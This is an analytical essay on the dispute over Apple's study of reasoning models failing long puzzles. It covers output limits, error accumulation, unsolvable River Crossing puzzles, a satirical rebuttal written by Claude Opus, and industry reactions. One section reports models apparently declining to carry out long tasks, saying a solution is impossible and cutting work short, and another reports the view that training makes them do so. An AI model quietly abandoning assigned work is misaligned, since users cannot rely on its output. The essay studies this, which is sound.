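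Gemini's gold-medal result in July 2025 came from a different contest, the International Mathematical Olympiad. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the contest had only one hard problem that year instead of the usual two, and that this problem was exceptionally hard. Even so, Petrov and colleagues' description of language models as "still far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning" was out of date within months.

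Marcus wrote that performance on hard programming problems "drops to zero when you control nicely for contamination", meaning leaked test problems. But the researchers took the same precautions with the easy and medium problems, and o4-mini solved 83 percent of the easy ones and more than half of the medium ones, so the drop to zero reflects difficulty. Fewer than 0.1 percent of contest participants can solve a problem from the hard group, and o4-mini's overall rating placed it in the top 1.5 percent of human contestants. In the same month, *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) reported that o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro could reach medal thresholds from past programming olympiads, though problems from past contests are more likely to have leaked.

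The kinds of problem that models failed are a better argument for Marcus. Models did well on problems that a contestant could solve by combining known techniques or working through a standard derivation, and worst on those that required noticing something new, as many game theory problems did. Marcus's account of distribution shift predicts this pattern.

The models seem to fail for different reasons on different tests, though. In the Tower of Hanoi, they seem to have had the right method but made mistakes carrying it out. Zheng and colleagues compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini with 125 by people of similar rating and found that the model was weak mostly in its ideas and relatively strong at writing the code. Petrov and colleagues also found mostly sound algebra alongside faulty logic. So the evidence consistently indicates that models are unreliable on hard problems, but it does not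 identify one missing ability.

### Which claim the skeptics hold

"AI cannot reason", "AI cannot reason reliably" and "language models alone cannot reach AGI" are separate claims. In The Guardian, Marcus wrote that the study had all but destroyed the notion that these models can "reason reliably". The accuracy results support the second claim well for the models Apple tested. If that claim is true, a model may sometimes reason, but it will make more errors as problems become larger or less familiar.

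Marcus sometimes goes further, as when he says the study challenges the idea that language models can reason "on any deep level", without defining a deep level. Anyone who claims flatly that the models cannot reason also has to explain their successes, such as Claude's nearly perfect record on the 31-move Tower of Hanoi. A skeptic who calls those successes pattern matching needs to specify what result would count as reasoning, and more failures on larger puzzles cannot settle that question.

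Marcus doubts that language models "on their own" will lead to AGI. He allows that other kinds of neural network might, especially ones that work well with symbols. His position is therefore narrower than a prediction that AGI is far off. It is also harder to test, because a success by a language model that runs code or uses a proof checker would not refute it.

Kambhampati's work supports the claim about reliability, since his group stresses that reasoning models cannot guarantee a correct answer. His argument about chains of thought is not evidence against AGI, because a model could reach correct answers through steps that no human can follow. He and his colleagues suggest that models might become more accurate if developers stopped trying to make those steps look like human language.

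## The case that the failures came from the test, and the authors' reply

Critics raised three main objections to the Apple study's method. They said that the longest Tower of Hanoi answers exceeded the models' output limit, that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and that the scoring counted an answer as a failure when a model had merely cut it short. The River Crossing objection is correct, and the length objection is correct for the largest puzzles. Neither explains why Claude failed at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks or at River Crossing with three actor–agent pairs.

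Many readers met all three objections in one short paper, which its author had meant as a joke.

### The joke that became the best-known rebuttal

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by C. Opus and Alex Lawsen, is dated 10 June, three days after the Apple study went online. "C. Opus" is Claude Opus 4, a language model made by Anthropic. Lawsen, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had the model write the paper. It has the equations, table and numbered references of an ordinary research comment, but its reference for the Apple study mistakenly gives the catalogue number of the DeepSeek-R1 paper.

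On 13 June 9to5Mac's *New paper pushes back on Apple’s LLM ‘reasoning collapse’ study* (2025) described Lawsen's paper as "a detailed rebuttal". By 21 June a third paper had appeared, with another "Illusion" added to its title. Economist Writing Every Day's *Illusions of Illusions of Reasoning* (2025) reprinted its abstract, which called Lawsen's paper "a compelling critique".

Lawsen then explained in an essay that he had intended the rebuttal as satire. According to The Decoder, he found the attention "kind of scary". A researcher told him that conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about the same quality. "That's when I realised I'd messed up," he wrote, a line Kellogg quotes in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*.

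Researchers went on using the paper anyway. In October 2025, *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) repeated the paper's incorrect formula for the length of an answer. In March 2026, *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) cited the paper as evidence that models can plan a solution even when they fail to carry it out. Pushkin and Abbé both list Apple, the company the joke was aimed at, as one of their two affiliations.

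The rebuttal was a joke, but Kellogg pointed out that it had found real problems in the study. Apple's researchers later changed two of the parts of their experiments that it had criticised.

### Answers too long to write out

The study prompted models to list every Tower of Hanoi move as three numbers in brackets: the disk, the peg it leaves and the peg it goes to. Each move takes roughly ten tokens, so one complete list for n disks takes about 10 × (2^n − 1) tokens. The Claude and DeepSeek models had a limit of 64,000 tokens.

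Opus and Lawsen first used a different formula, 5 × (2^n − 1)². It assumes that a model has to write out the whole list again at every step, which the prompt did not require.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens for one list, at ten a move | Tokens by the joke paper's first formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 4,805 |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 80,645 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 325,125 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | about 84 million |
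| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | about 335 million |

The first formula would make the seven-disk puzzle impossible within 64,000 tokens, yet Claude solved it in a good share of its attempts. The formula also does not support the paper's conclusion that the largest puzzle Claude could solve had seven or eight disks. A corrected version used ten tokens a move, put the limit at 12 or 13 disks and conceded that the collapse came earlier. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* repeats the squared formula, by which eight disks would need more than 300,000 tokens. It then sets a limit of 30,000 tokens for puzzles of up to eight disks and reports that token limits were not the main constraint.

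With eight disks, a model could write the complete list about 25 times before it ran out of space. The list would still fit if the ten-token estimate were five times too low, so the output limit alone cannot explain a collapse at eight disks.

The length objection does hold for the largest puzzles. The June version included Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 15 disks, and no model with a 64,000-token limit could have written out a solution, however well it reasoned. Marcus, who defended the study, called the objection a "partial truth" and said the authors should have dealt with it. In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues removed all Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

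Twelve disks may still be too many. The prompt's instructions were to include a complete list of moves whenever exploring a solution in the chain of thought, and again in the final answer. A model that followed them would write the twelve-disk list at least twice, which takes about 81,900 tokens. This makes little difference to the study's conclusions, because accuracy had reached zero well before twelve disks.

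The authors' main reply is that the models made mistakes early in their lists of moves, whereas a model that had run out of space would have gone wrong at the end. With eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255. With ten disks, it came within about the first 100 moves out of 1,023.

A subtler version of the objection is that a model might not attempt a full solution if it predicts that the answer will be long. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, from a group at the Spanish National Research Council, tested this with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The group asked for a fixed number of moves at a time and started each request from the position the last one had reached, so no single answer had to be long. The model made ten attempts at each size from three to ten disks. Its success rate still dropped off at about eight disks.

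The same group then had two copies of the model take turns. The copies did worse, and began to struggle at four disks. In most of these attempts they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without finishing, a failure unrelated to the output limit.

### Whether small errors add up

Many critics explained the collapse more simply, arguing that even a very reliable model makes occasional mistakes and the scoring allowed none. Meyerson and colleagues (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, 2025) point out that an error rate of one in a thousand looks excellent on an ordinary test but makes failure inevitable on a task of many thousands of steps.

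The simplest version of the explanation assumes that a model has the same probability e of getting each move wrong, regardless of earlier moves. Its chance of completing m moves without a mistake is then (1 − e)^m. If the first error with eight disks comes near move 45 on average, e is about 1/45, or 2.2 percent. The chance of completing all 255 moves without a mistake is then about 0.3 percent, which looks like a collapse.

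At an error rate of 2.2 percent per move, a model should solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, only about half the time, but Claude's accuracy on it was nearly perfect. Treating move 45 as the median instead of the average lowers the error rate to about 1.5 percent and raises the predicted success to 62 percent, which is still far too low.

The calculation also fails in the other direction. If "nearly perfect" means 98 percent, the error rate per move is below 0.1 percent, and the model should solve eight disks about 85 percent of the time. No constant error rate gives both results. Opus and Lawsen also rejected this sort of calculation, arguing that models notice their limits and adapt to them. The study's own accuracy figures are a better reason to reject it.

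Errors could still add up in some other way. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate does not fit the data. They propose instead that small errors occur in attention, the part of a language model that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. These errors would accumulate over the length of the text, and the model would write a wrong token once the total passed a threshold. Accuracy would then be almost perfect on short tasks and drop quickly as tasks got longer.

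Their formula has two parameters, a noise level r and a number q, which is roughly how many wrong tokens compete with the right one. If q is 2, accuracy on a task of length c is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)). For example, if r is set so that a model solves 98 percent of 31-move puzzles, the formula gives a success rate of about 6 percent at 255 moves. That is much closer to what Apple's researchers saw than the 85 percent a constant error rate would give.

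Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight kinds of task, including a version of the Tower of Hanoi, with DeepSeek-R1 and two Gemini models. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for the first c moves of a ten-disk solution, gave the disks random labels so that a memorized list would not help, and stated a rule that determines each move directly. Accuracy fell in the same way as in the Apple study, and the formula fitted the decline. They concluded that the decline came from an accumulation of small random errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

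The good fit makes their explanation plausible, but other mechanisms could produce a curve of the same shape. The formula also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked again once the prompt forced the model to use one method, so the researchers suspect that the model had been switching methods as the numbers got longer. If so, that resembles the inconsistency that Apple's researchers criticized. Accumulating noise also doesn't obviously explain why first errors came later with ten disks than with eight.

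The authors' published reply addresses a narrower claim, that the collapse comes from random sampling. A language model normally chooses each token with some randomness, so an unlucky choice becomes likely over a long list of moves. A setting called temperature controls this randomness, and at zero the model always picks the token it rates most likely. Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, and it did slightly worse. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2 percent under normal sampling. In Blocks World, it failed with four blocks, compared with a 44.1 percent success rate under normal sampling.

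This is a fair answer to the claim about sampling, for that one model. It doesn't address the noise that Raju and Netrapalli describe, which would arise inside the model at any temperature. The test is also weaker than it looks, because at temperature zero a model should give much the same answer to the same prompt every time, and repeated attempts therefore add little information.

Better evidence comes from giving the model one move at a time. If errors depend on the text that has built up, starting fresh for each move should reduce them. Meyerson and colleagues split the Tower of Hanoi this way, took votes among several answers for each move, and completed more than a million moves without an error. The Spanish group had also split the puzzle, but it did not use voting to catch mistakes.

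Pushkin and Abbé explain why voting works so well here. They gave models the solution strategy and asked for single moves. In the Tower of Hanoi, the error rate of OpenAI's o4-mini stayed at or below 8 percent for every move, in puzzles of up to 12 disks. An 8 percent chance of error on each move would ruin a long solution, but a vote nearly always picks the right move when the model is right more than nine times out of ten.

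In Checker Jumping, by contrast, most moves had almost no errors, but with 12 or more checkers of each colour, o4-mini got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. Voting cannot fix those errors, because the wrong answer gets the most votes. The hard moves also differed from model to model, which suggests that they are not hard in themselves. "Small errors add up" is therefore a reasonable description of the Tower of Hanoi failures, provided that the error rate can grow with the length of the text, but not of the Checker Jumping failures, where the models repeatedly made the same mistakes.

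### River Crossing puzzles with no solution

Opus and Lawsen correctly pointed out that the study's River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs cannot be solved with a boat that holds three. A model that said so would have scored zero, the same as a model that wrote nonsense. Opus and Lawsen write as though models had actually given the correct answer and lost marks for it, but they quote no example. Even without one, the zeros for those puzzles are meaningless.

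The revised version includes only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. Shojaee and colleagues write that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" with six or more pairs, where the best boat has four seats, and that this makes the puzzle less suitable for testing planning. They do not say outright that their original puzzles had no solution.

They have a point about the four-seat boat, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. Every actor stays with their own agent, so no rule is broken, and each round trip moves one more pair across. Repeating this takes 2n − 3 crossings for n pairs, or 197 for a hundred, and the solver never has to search.

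This helps to interpret the most striking result in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, that Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. The group presents this as a sign that the earlier failures came from unsolvable puzzles. The result shows that the model could write out about 200 correct moves, but it is much weaker evidence of planning. The model used the most tokens and succeeded least often on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, which can be solved only by splitting pairs up in the right order.

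The authors' other, stronger defence is that Claude had already failed the 11-move puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, which neither the output limit nor the impossible puzzles can explain. The appendix includes an example in which Claude fails with only two pairs. In its chain of thought, it rejects several legal positions because it mistakenly thinks an agent is missing from the bank. It then accepts a position in which one actor is with the other's agent, and gives the illegal list of moves as its answer.

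The authors selected that example, so it shows that such failures happened but not how often. The models Apple tested did fail with three pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was available within weeks of the study's publication, did not. It had little trouble with the puzzles for a two-seat boat.

### Answers that stop early

The objection about scoring rests on what models wrote when they stopped. The X user @scaling01 reran the Tower of Hanoi test and posted some of the output. In one line, which Opus and Lawsen quote, a model wrote "The pattern continues" and said it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. Opus and Lawsen argue that an automatic scorer cannot distinguish a model that is unable to solve a puzzle from one that declines to write out the full solution.

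The argument is convincing for fifteen disks. A complete list of moves would take about 330,000 tokens, more than five times the limit, so stopping early was the only sensible choice. Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made the same point about the shrinking chains of thought. The Decoder quotes him calling them "evidence of good judgment on the part of the models".

This argument is less convincing for eight disks, where a complete list takes 2,550 tokens. It would be unfair to fail a model that wrote 40 correct moves and then said it was stopping, but not one that wrote a wrong move at that point, and the authors say their simulator found wrong moves. Their description of the scoring does not mention lists that are correct but incomplete, so some of the failures may be lists of this kind. Opus and Lawsen do not say how many disks the quoted answer was for, or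 which model wrote it.

To get around the problem of length, Opus and Lawsen asked for a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks, instead of asking for the list itself. They report "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5, with answers of under 5,000 tokens. They give no percentages or number of attempts, and they say in a footnote that they could not afford enough trials for a strong statistical sample. They also describe these as "the same models" that Apple tested, but of the four, Apple tested only Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

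The result is still easy to believe, and it confirms that these models know the method. Whether writing the program should count as reasoning about the puzzle is a separate dispute. The test is limited as an explanation of the collapse because it replaces the part of the task on which the models failed.

The revised version filters out wrongly formatted attempts, but Shojaee and colleagues do not report how many answers were removed or explain how the filter treated those that broke off with "the pattern continues", so the scoring question remains open. Their percentages also do not always match the 25 attempts they describe. With 25 attempts, accuracy can only be a multiple of 4 percent, so the 18.2 percent reported for DeepSeek-R1 must come from a different number of attempts. A count of the failed answers, divided into wrong moves and early stops, would have resolved most of this.

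### A second puzzle with the method supplied

Critics also questioned the finding that models did no better when the prompt contained the solution method. They argued that if a model already knows how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, giving it the method should not help. Shojaee and colleagues accepted that this needed testing and repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, which they thought the models knew less well. Supplying a method made no meaningful difference there either, and they concluded that models have a general difficulty carrying out logical steps.

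The two methods are not comparable, though. The Tower of Hanoi method determines every move. The Checker Jumping method is a search procedure that tells the solver to go through the checkers, try each possible slide or jump, and back up at a dead end. A model that followed it faithfully could write out many useless moves before finding the solution. The authors say the models only had to execute the steps they were given, but in Checker Jumping those steps included most of the work of solving the puzzle.

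Checker Jumping does have a direct strategy, and Pushkin and Abbé put it in their prompt. When they made one request per move, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 11 checkers of each colour in 14 percent of runs, and adding voting raised this to 76 percent. The models in the Apple study had collapsed at about four of each colour. Some of the difference must come from the newer model and from splitting up the task, so it is impossible to tell how much comes from the better instructions. To find out, Apple's researchers would have to give their original models the direct strategy and ask for the whole solution at once, which they did not do in the revised version of their paper.

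## How AI companies and software developers responded

The companies whose models failed the puzzles mostly stayed out of the debate over the study. OpenAI declined to comment to The Guardian, which had also contacted Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. None of the four appears to have published a formal reply since.

### What the companies said

A few days later, an OpenAI spokesman told Christopher Mims of The Wall Street Journal that the reasoning methods in OpenAI's models were "already laying the foundation for agents" that can use tools and solve harder problems. He spoke about products and did not dispute Apple's measurements or mention the puzzles. Mims's column appeared on 14 June, and Bownds (2025) reposted it as *AI 'The Illusion of Thinking'*.

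The companies had earlier claims to defend. ITPro's *‘A complete accuracy collapse’* noted that OpenAI had said its first reasoning models thought problems through "much like a person would". Anthropic had presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a model more for real business tasks than for mathematics and computer science problems. ITPro thought customers might now doubt the models they had bought. The study is a bigger problem for OpenAI's claim than for Anthropic's, because its puzzles, such as listing the 255 moves that solve an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi, are unlike most business tasks.

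Two chief executives commented on AI's abilities around this time but were not replying to Apple. On 10 June, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on his personal blog that "we have recently built systems that are smarter than people in many ways", in an essay forecasting AI's next decade. RCR Wireless' *Bookmarks* set the line beside the Apple study. Later in 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called talk of "PhD-level" AI nonsense and said current systems lack the reasoning abilities of great scientists, as Tangermann reported. He was talking about AI in general, but this was a notable concession from the head of a leading laboratory.

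On 16 June, Blackman (2025) wrongly reported in the RCR Wireless article *Anthropic fires back* that Anthropic had responded to Apple's study. The response was Lawsen's joke paper, which listed its first author as "C. Opus, Anthropic". The site added a correction, but the article still ends by describing a stand-off between the leader in reasoning models and the laggard.

In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, called Apple's results "wrong". He blamed a training quirk in now-obsolete models and said that models from GPT-5.5 onward do not have the problem. By then, an OpenAI model had solved a famous research problem in mathematics.

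"Wrong" is too strong even by Bubeck's account. If a quirk of training made the models fail, Apple's researchers measured the failure correctly but were mistaken to call it fundamental. His remark also implies that OpenAI's models had the fault until GPT-5.5, including all those it sold when the study appeared. Quanta's article does not identify the quirk or give puzzle scores for the newer models. Bubeck said it would be interesting to revisit the results.

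Not all researchers with ties to the companies agree with him. Tal Linzen, whose grammar test resembled Apple's, also works at Google. He told Quanta Magazine that people want an AI system to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not they call that reasoning.

### The argument from usefulness

A common response among people who build things with language models was that the limit is real but matters little. Simon Willison, who had only skimmed the paper, saw it as a more thorough version of the trick questions people already used to expose the models' failings. Marcus had asked why anyone still thought such models were the direct route to AGI. Willison answered that he cared "whether they have useful applications today, once you've understood their limitations", not whether they would lead to AGI. Reasoning models could solve many problems that earlier models could not, and he found them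 even more interesting when they could use tools.

Willison is right that a program can be useful without leading to AGI, but this does not show that Apple's researchers were mistaken. Marcus replied that he could criticize claims that AGI was imminent even though the models had some use. Willison and Marcus disagree less about usefulness than they appear to in this exchange. In his first essay on the study, Marcus expected language models to remain useful for at least a decade, especially for coding, brainstorming and writing.

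Some people who had welcomed the skeptical reading agreed with Willison on this point. On 17 June the Apple commentator John Gruber wrote "Count me in with Willison", adding that he was mostly interested in whether the systems were useful, and how. The venture capitalist Josh Wolfe told Mims that the systems would generate value for users whether or not they could reason. The podcaster Nathaniel Whittemore made the same argument about businesses in *No, Apple's New AI Paper Doesn't Undermine Reasoning Models*.

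Others expected the limit to change as models improved. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who studies practical uses of AI, wrote on LinkedIn that the "conclusions are being vastly overstated", according to Tech Brew. He also thought it premature to say that language models were hitting a wall. VentureBeat reported that he compared the idea to earlier warnings of "model collapse", the prediction that models would get worse as they trained on text written by other models. He was more cautious with Mims, saying he "wouldn't be surprised if these limitations are overcome in practice" before long. The failure of one pessimistic prediction is weak evidence against another. Mollick's better reason was that models kept improving and researchers kept developing new methods.

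Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, wrote in Interconnects' *The rise of reasoning machines* (2025) that the study showed real limits, and he doubted that a single chain of thought would ever be enough for such large problems. He thought models might learn to solve them by running code, or by making several passes and keeping notes in a memory. Lambert considered new methods necessary, so he disagreed with Apple's researchers mainly about what the failures meant.

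### Did the models decline to do the work?

Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, went further than Willison and disputed the test itself, although he does not believe that language models are on the path to superintelligence.

Goedecke first argued that the puzzles are a worse test of reasoning than mathematics or code. Apple's researchers had worried about test problems leaking into training data, yet they chose famous puzzles with published solutions. Developers had also trained reasoning models on mathematics and programming, so the models might have better methods for those than for puzzles. He compared the study to judging progress in AI by how well models write Petrarchan sonnets. In his view, the researchers chose puzzles because their size is easy to adjust, not because they test reasoning well.

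This objection somewhat weakens the broad wording of the study's conclusion, but it applies less to the measurements. If the Tower of Hanoi appeared many times in the training data, the models should have solved it more easily, which makes the collapse at eight disks more surprising. A method that works only on the kinds of problems developers trained for is also roughly what Marcus means by a failure to generalize.

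Goedecke's second argument concerns what the models were doing when they failed. He gave some of Apple's prompts to DeepSeek-R1 and read its chain of thought. With ten disks, the model identified the standard method, calculated that the solution takes 1,023 moves, and wrote that "generating all those moves manually is impossible". It then looked for a shortcut without finding one. With fewer disks, it wrote a paragraph or two about how tedious the task would be and then worked through the moves. The remarks about tedium appeared even when Goedecke explicitly told it to go step by step.

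Goedecke concluded that at around eight or nine disks, the Tower of Hanoi test stops measuring whether a model can carry out the procedure and starts measuring whether it can invent a way to avoid it. That would also explain why the chains of thought got shorter on large puzzles. He expected that a developer could prompt or train a model to persist, but he did not try the training himself.

Goedecke had seen only DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, and said he would concede the point if other models behaved differently. Some evidence about Claude comes from an X post by @scaling01, who had rerun the Tower of Hanoi test, which Zvi included in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*. According to the post, with more than about seven disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet stated the problem and the algorithm, then wrote out its solution without first working through the individual moves. This differs somewhat from the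 behavior Goedecke described, because Claude still gave an answer, while DeepSeek-R1 did not list the moves at all.

The economist Kevin Bryan suggested that reasoning models might cut their work short because developers train them to. In a post that Zvi quoted, he compared them to a person who has five minutes for a problem that needs an hour and so gives an approximate answer. Bryan said that more computation keeps improving results in nearly every field where it has been tried. The companies can let a model run for longer, but their customers get one trained not to "overthink". If he is right, the shrinking chains of thought result from a product decision and are little evidence of the limits of inference-time scaling. He relied partly, though, on the companies' internal tests, which outsiders cannot check.

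The models made illegal moves in their eight-disk answers, which is evidence against the idea that they simply declined to solve the puzzle. The Spanish group's experiment is also evidence against it, since success still dropped when the group split the task into less tedious requests. The failures on short River Crossing puzzles are even harder to explain this way. Goedecke added a note to his essay acknowledging that he had focused on the Tower of Hanoi, and called this the best counter-argument he had received.

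Reading a motive into a chain of thought is also difficult because a model can write that a task is impossible without that being the reason it stops. Kambhampati's objection therefore applies to Goedecke as much as to Apple's researchers. Goedecke's account is plausible for the largest towers but does not explain the whole collapse.

Whether the model refused or failed may not matter much to someone who needs a task finished. Colin Fraser, whom Zvi also quoted, observed that the researchers gave the model instructions and told it to do the steps, and "It doesn't do the steps". Zvi objected that this does not prove the model can't do them. However, a refusal is easier to fix, and easier to notice if the output makes it explicit.

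### Whether users can rely on a model

Pierre-Carl Langlais, who writes as Alexander Doria, trains language models at the French company Pleias. According to VentureBeat, he thought the choice between "pattern matching" and "reasoning" was too crude and that models might be learning partial heuristics, or rules of thumb that work in some cases but not others. Lawrence Chan of METR also wrote about this middle ground. Langlais offered the idea as a correction to the skeptics, but it also describes their worry about using these models in practice, because users do not know where a heuristic stops working.

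Marcus had already warned that success on small puzzles can mislead users. When others objected that bigger models would do better, he agreed that they might, but his main answer was that nobody can know in advance which model is big enough for which problem. He argued that a slightly different task might have a different breaking point, so users would have to keep testing everything.

Willison's condition, that users first understand the limitations, is harder to meet than it sounds because ordinary testing does not reliably reveal them. Suppose a company gives a model 25 five-disk puzzles and it solves them all. The company can be 95 percent confident that the model's failure rate on five-disk puzzles is below about 11 percent, since a model that failed more often would have less than a 5 percent chance of solving all 25 (0.887^25 ≈ 0.05). But the company could not have learned from this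 test that Claude failed almost every time on eight disks.

Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute describes a similar problem in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*. People who are good at one task are often good at similar ones, but an AI model may do very well on one problem and fail on a similar one. Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, saying that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people". Employers who judge a model as they would a job applicant will sometimes be badly misled.

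Marcus also cited a Salesforce study in which models scored only 35 percent on customer-relations tasks that took several exchanges. He thought such tasks "presumably" required the same algorithmic precision as the puzzles. That is a guess, because a conversation can go wrong in ways that a puzzle cannot, for instance if the model never asks for a missing detail. Still, the Salesforce result is better evidence about business use than the puzzle results are.

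Developers can partly address the problem by checking the model's output. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 18.2 percent of the time on eight disks, so a program that checked each list of moves and asked again after a failure would need between five and six attempts on average (1 ÷ 0.182), assuming the attempts were independent. That may be practical. On larger towers, where the success rate is near zero, asking again would not help, and a developer would do better to follow VentureBeat's advice to split the task up, store intermediate results outside the model or ask for code. Marcus saw the success with code as support for his view that neural networks need symbolic programs, though he warned that the models' code was not reliable either.

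By 2026, developers commonly paired models with conventional software. Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that one reason the best systems work is that such software often guides the models and verifies what they produce, and Mitchell agreed. Coding agents work this way. Developers kept using the models, as Willison had said they would, largely by adding the outside checks that Kambhampati's group had recommended in 2024.

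Checking a model's answers works best when a program can tell whether they are right. A program can test code by running it, but it can't simulate how a business plan would turn out. Jorge Ortiz, an engineering professor at Rutgers whose laboratory uses reasoning models, told Mims that the ideas AI generates "still require quite a bit of auditing". For taxes, he recommended something more like TurboTax than ChatGPT.

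## Whether failing a long puzzle shows an absence of reasoning

People who argue about the Apple study often mean different things by "reasoning", so they can take the same result as evidence for or against it. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time and the eight-disk version almost never.

### Four meanings of the word

Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay on AI reasoning describes reasoning as reaching a sound conclusion through intermediate steps that follow logically from each other, which is close to the everyday meaning. A correct solution to the five-disk Tower of Hanoi is a chain of 31 legal moves that ends at the goal. By this standard, the models reasoned on small puzzles but not on large ones. A skeptic can object that a model may have memorized the five-disk solution. The collapse at eight disks is consistent with memorization, but also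 with a model that applies the right method and loses track of where the disks are.

Shojaee and colleagues often mean something stricter by reasoning. Their revised abstract describes "limitations in exact computation", which treats reasoning as carrying out a procedure of any length without error. The models fail this test, but so does every human, and a program of a few lines passes it. Hardly anyone would say that the program reasons better than its programmer, so exact execution can be at most part of what "reasoning" means.

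Marcus cares most about how models handle unfamiliar problems. The puzzles test this poorly, because outsiders don't know how familiar each one was to the models. Melanie Mitchell raises another difficulty in the Quanta Magazine podcast episode *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). Five years earlier, she had said that AI systems could not transfer their brilliance to a new domain. She now finds it hard to say what transfer would mean for a model trained on nearly everything people have written about mathematics.

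Reasoning can also mean reaching an answer by the right kind of process. Iman Mirzadeh, the study's co-lead author, meant this when he told Marcus that the models' process was not logical. Accuracy scores are weak evidence about that process, since a model can make a mistake while reasoning soundly or get the correct answer from memory.

The introduction to the revised version of the study reports that the models lack "generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks", but the conclusion broadens this to a lack of "generalizable reasoning capabilities". The experiments support the introduction's narrower claim much better.

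Names add to the confusion. The Quanta Magazine essay cites a 1976 warning by the computer scientist Drew McDermott about researchers who call part of a program "UNDERSTAND" and then assume that it understands. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood. The terms "reasoning model", "chain of thought" and "illusion of thinking" invite the same mistake.

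### Competence and performance

Even when people agree on what "reasoning" means, failing a task doesn't always show that the ability is missing. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge or ability someone has, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, gives the example of a native English speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday". The speaker knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip, whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge.

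Babies drop their toys because they control their hands poorly, not because they know nothing about gravity. When psychologists show them an object floating without support, they look at it longer than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that it surprises them.

Firestone wants the same care with machines. One image-recognition program labelled a meaningless pattern of bars "crossword puzzle", but it had to pick from a fixed list of labels. When Firestone and a colleague gave people a similarly limited choice, the participants agreed with such programs more often than chance would predict.

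Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models. They observe that researchers readily doubt whether a good score reflects a real ability, but seldom doubt whether a bad score reflects the lack of one. A model may fail because of something incidental to the ability, which they call an auxiliary factor. For example, researchers can test grammar by asking a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to them. Models often do better on the second test, because the first requires answering a question about the grammar as well as knowing it.

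Too little computation can also hide an ability. A student who fails a problem in mental arithmetic may solve it with pen and paper, and a reasoning model may fail with a small token budget and succeed with a larger one. Or a network may have learned both a general method and a cruder one that interferes with it. Researchers have seen this in small networks trained on arithmetic, but nobody has shown that it happens in the puzzles.

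Deciding which demands are incidental is harder. Millière and Rathkopf call a demand auxiliary if it is conceptually independent of the ability the test is meant to measure. If that ability is working out how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, writing out 255 moves is auxiliary, and a model that states the method has already shown the ability. But if the ability is carrying out a long procedure, writing out the moves is what the test is meant to measure. Apple's researchers and their critics can therefore both apply the distinction correctly and still disagree, because they want to measure different abilities.

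### When a failure counts against an ability

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that passing or failing one test does not prove whether an ability is present. Some failures are still strong evidence that it is absent. Firestone gives the example of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whom researchers raised among people and taught American Sign Language, in case chimpanzees' throats could not form English words. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he did not need to speak, his failure was good evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

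Firestone also gives an example from machines, in which a group trained nine image-recognition networks to tell whether two shapes were the same, a task even ducklings can do. The networks stayed at or near chance. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still not reliably above chance after a million. Neither blurred vision nor a restricted choice of answers could explain the gap.

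Failing a test is evidence that a system lacks an ability to the extent that the test has removed other plausible obstacles. That evidence applies only to the systems tested, and Firestone's conclusion is about that type of network, not machines in general.

At eight disks, the models Apple tested had plenty of room to write the answer, so the output limit doesn't explain their failures. They may have given up, as Sean Goedecke suspected after reading DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Lost in Context*. They gave six models Tower of Hanoi puzzles with up to 12 disks, 30 at each size. A panel of language models then searched the chains of thought for remarks such as "exceeds my capacity". The researchers used these results to separate failures in which a model made such a remark and gave up from failures in which it tried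 and went wrong.

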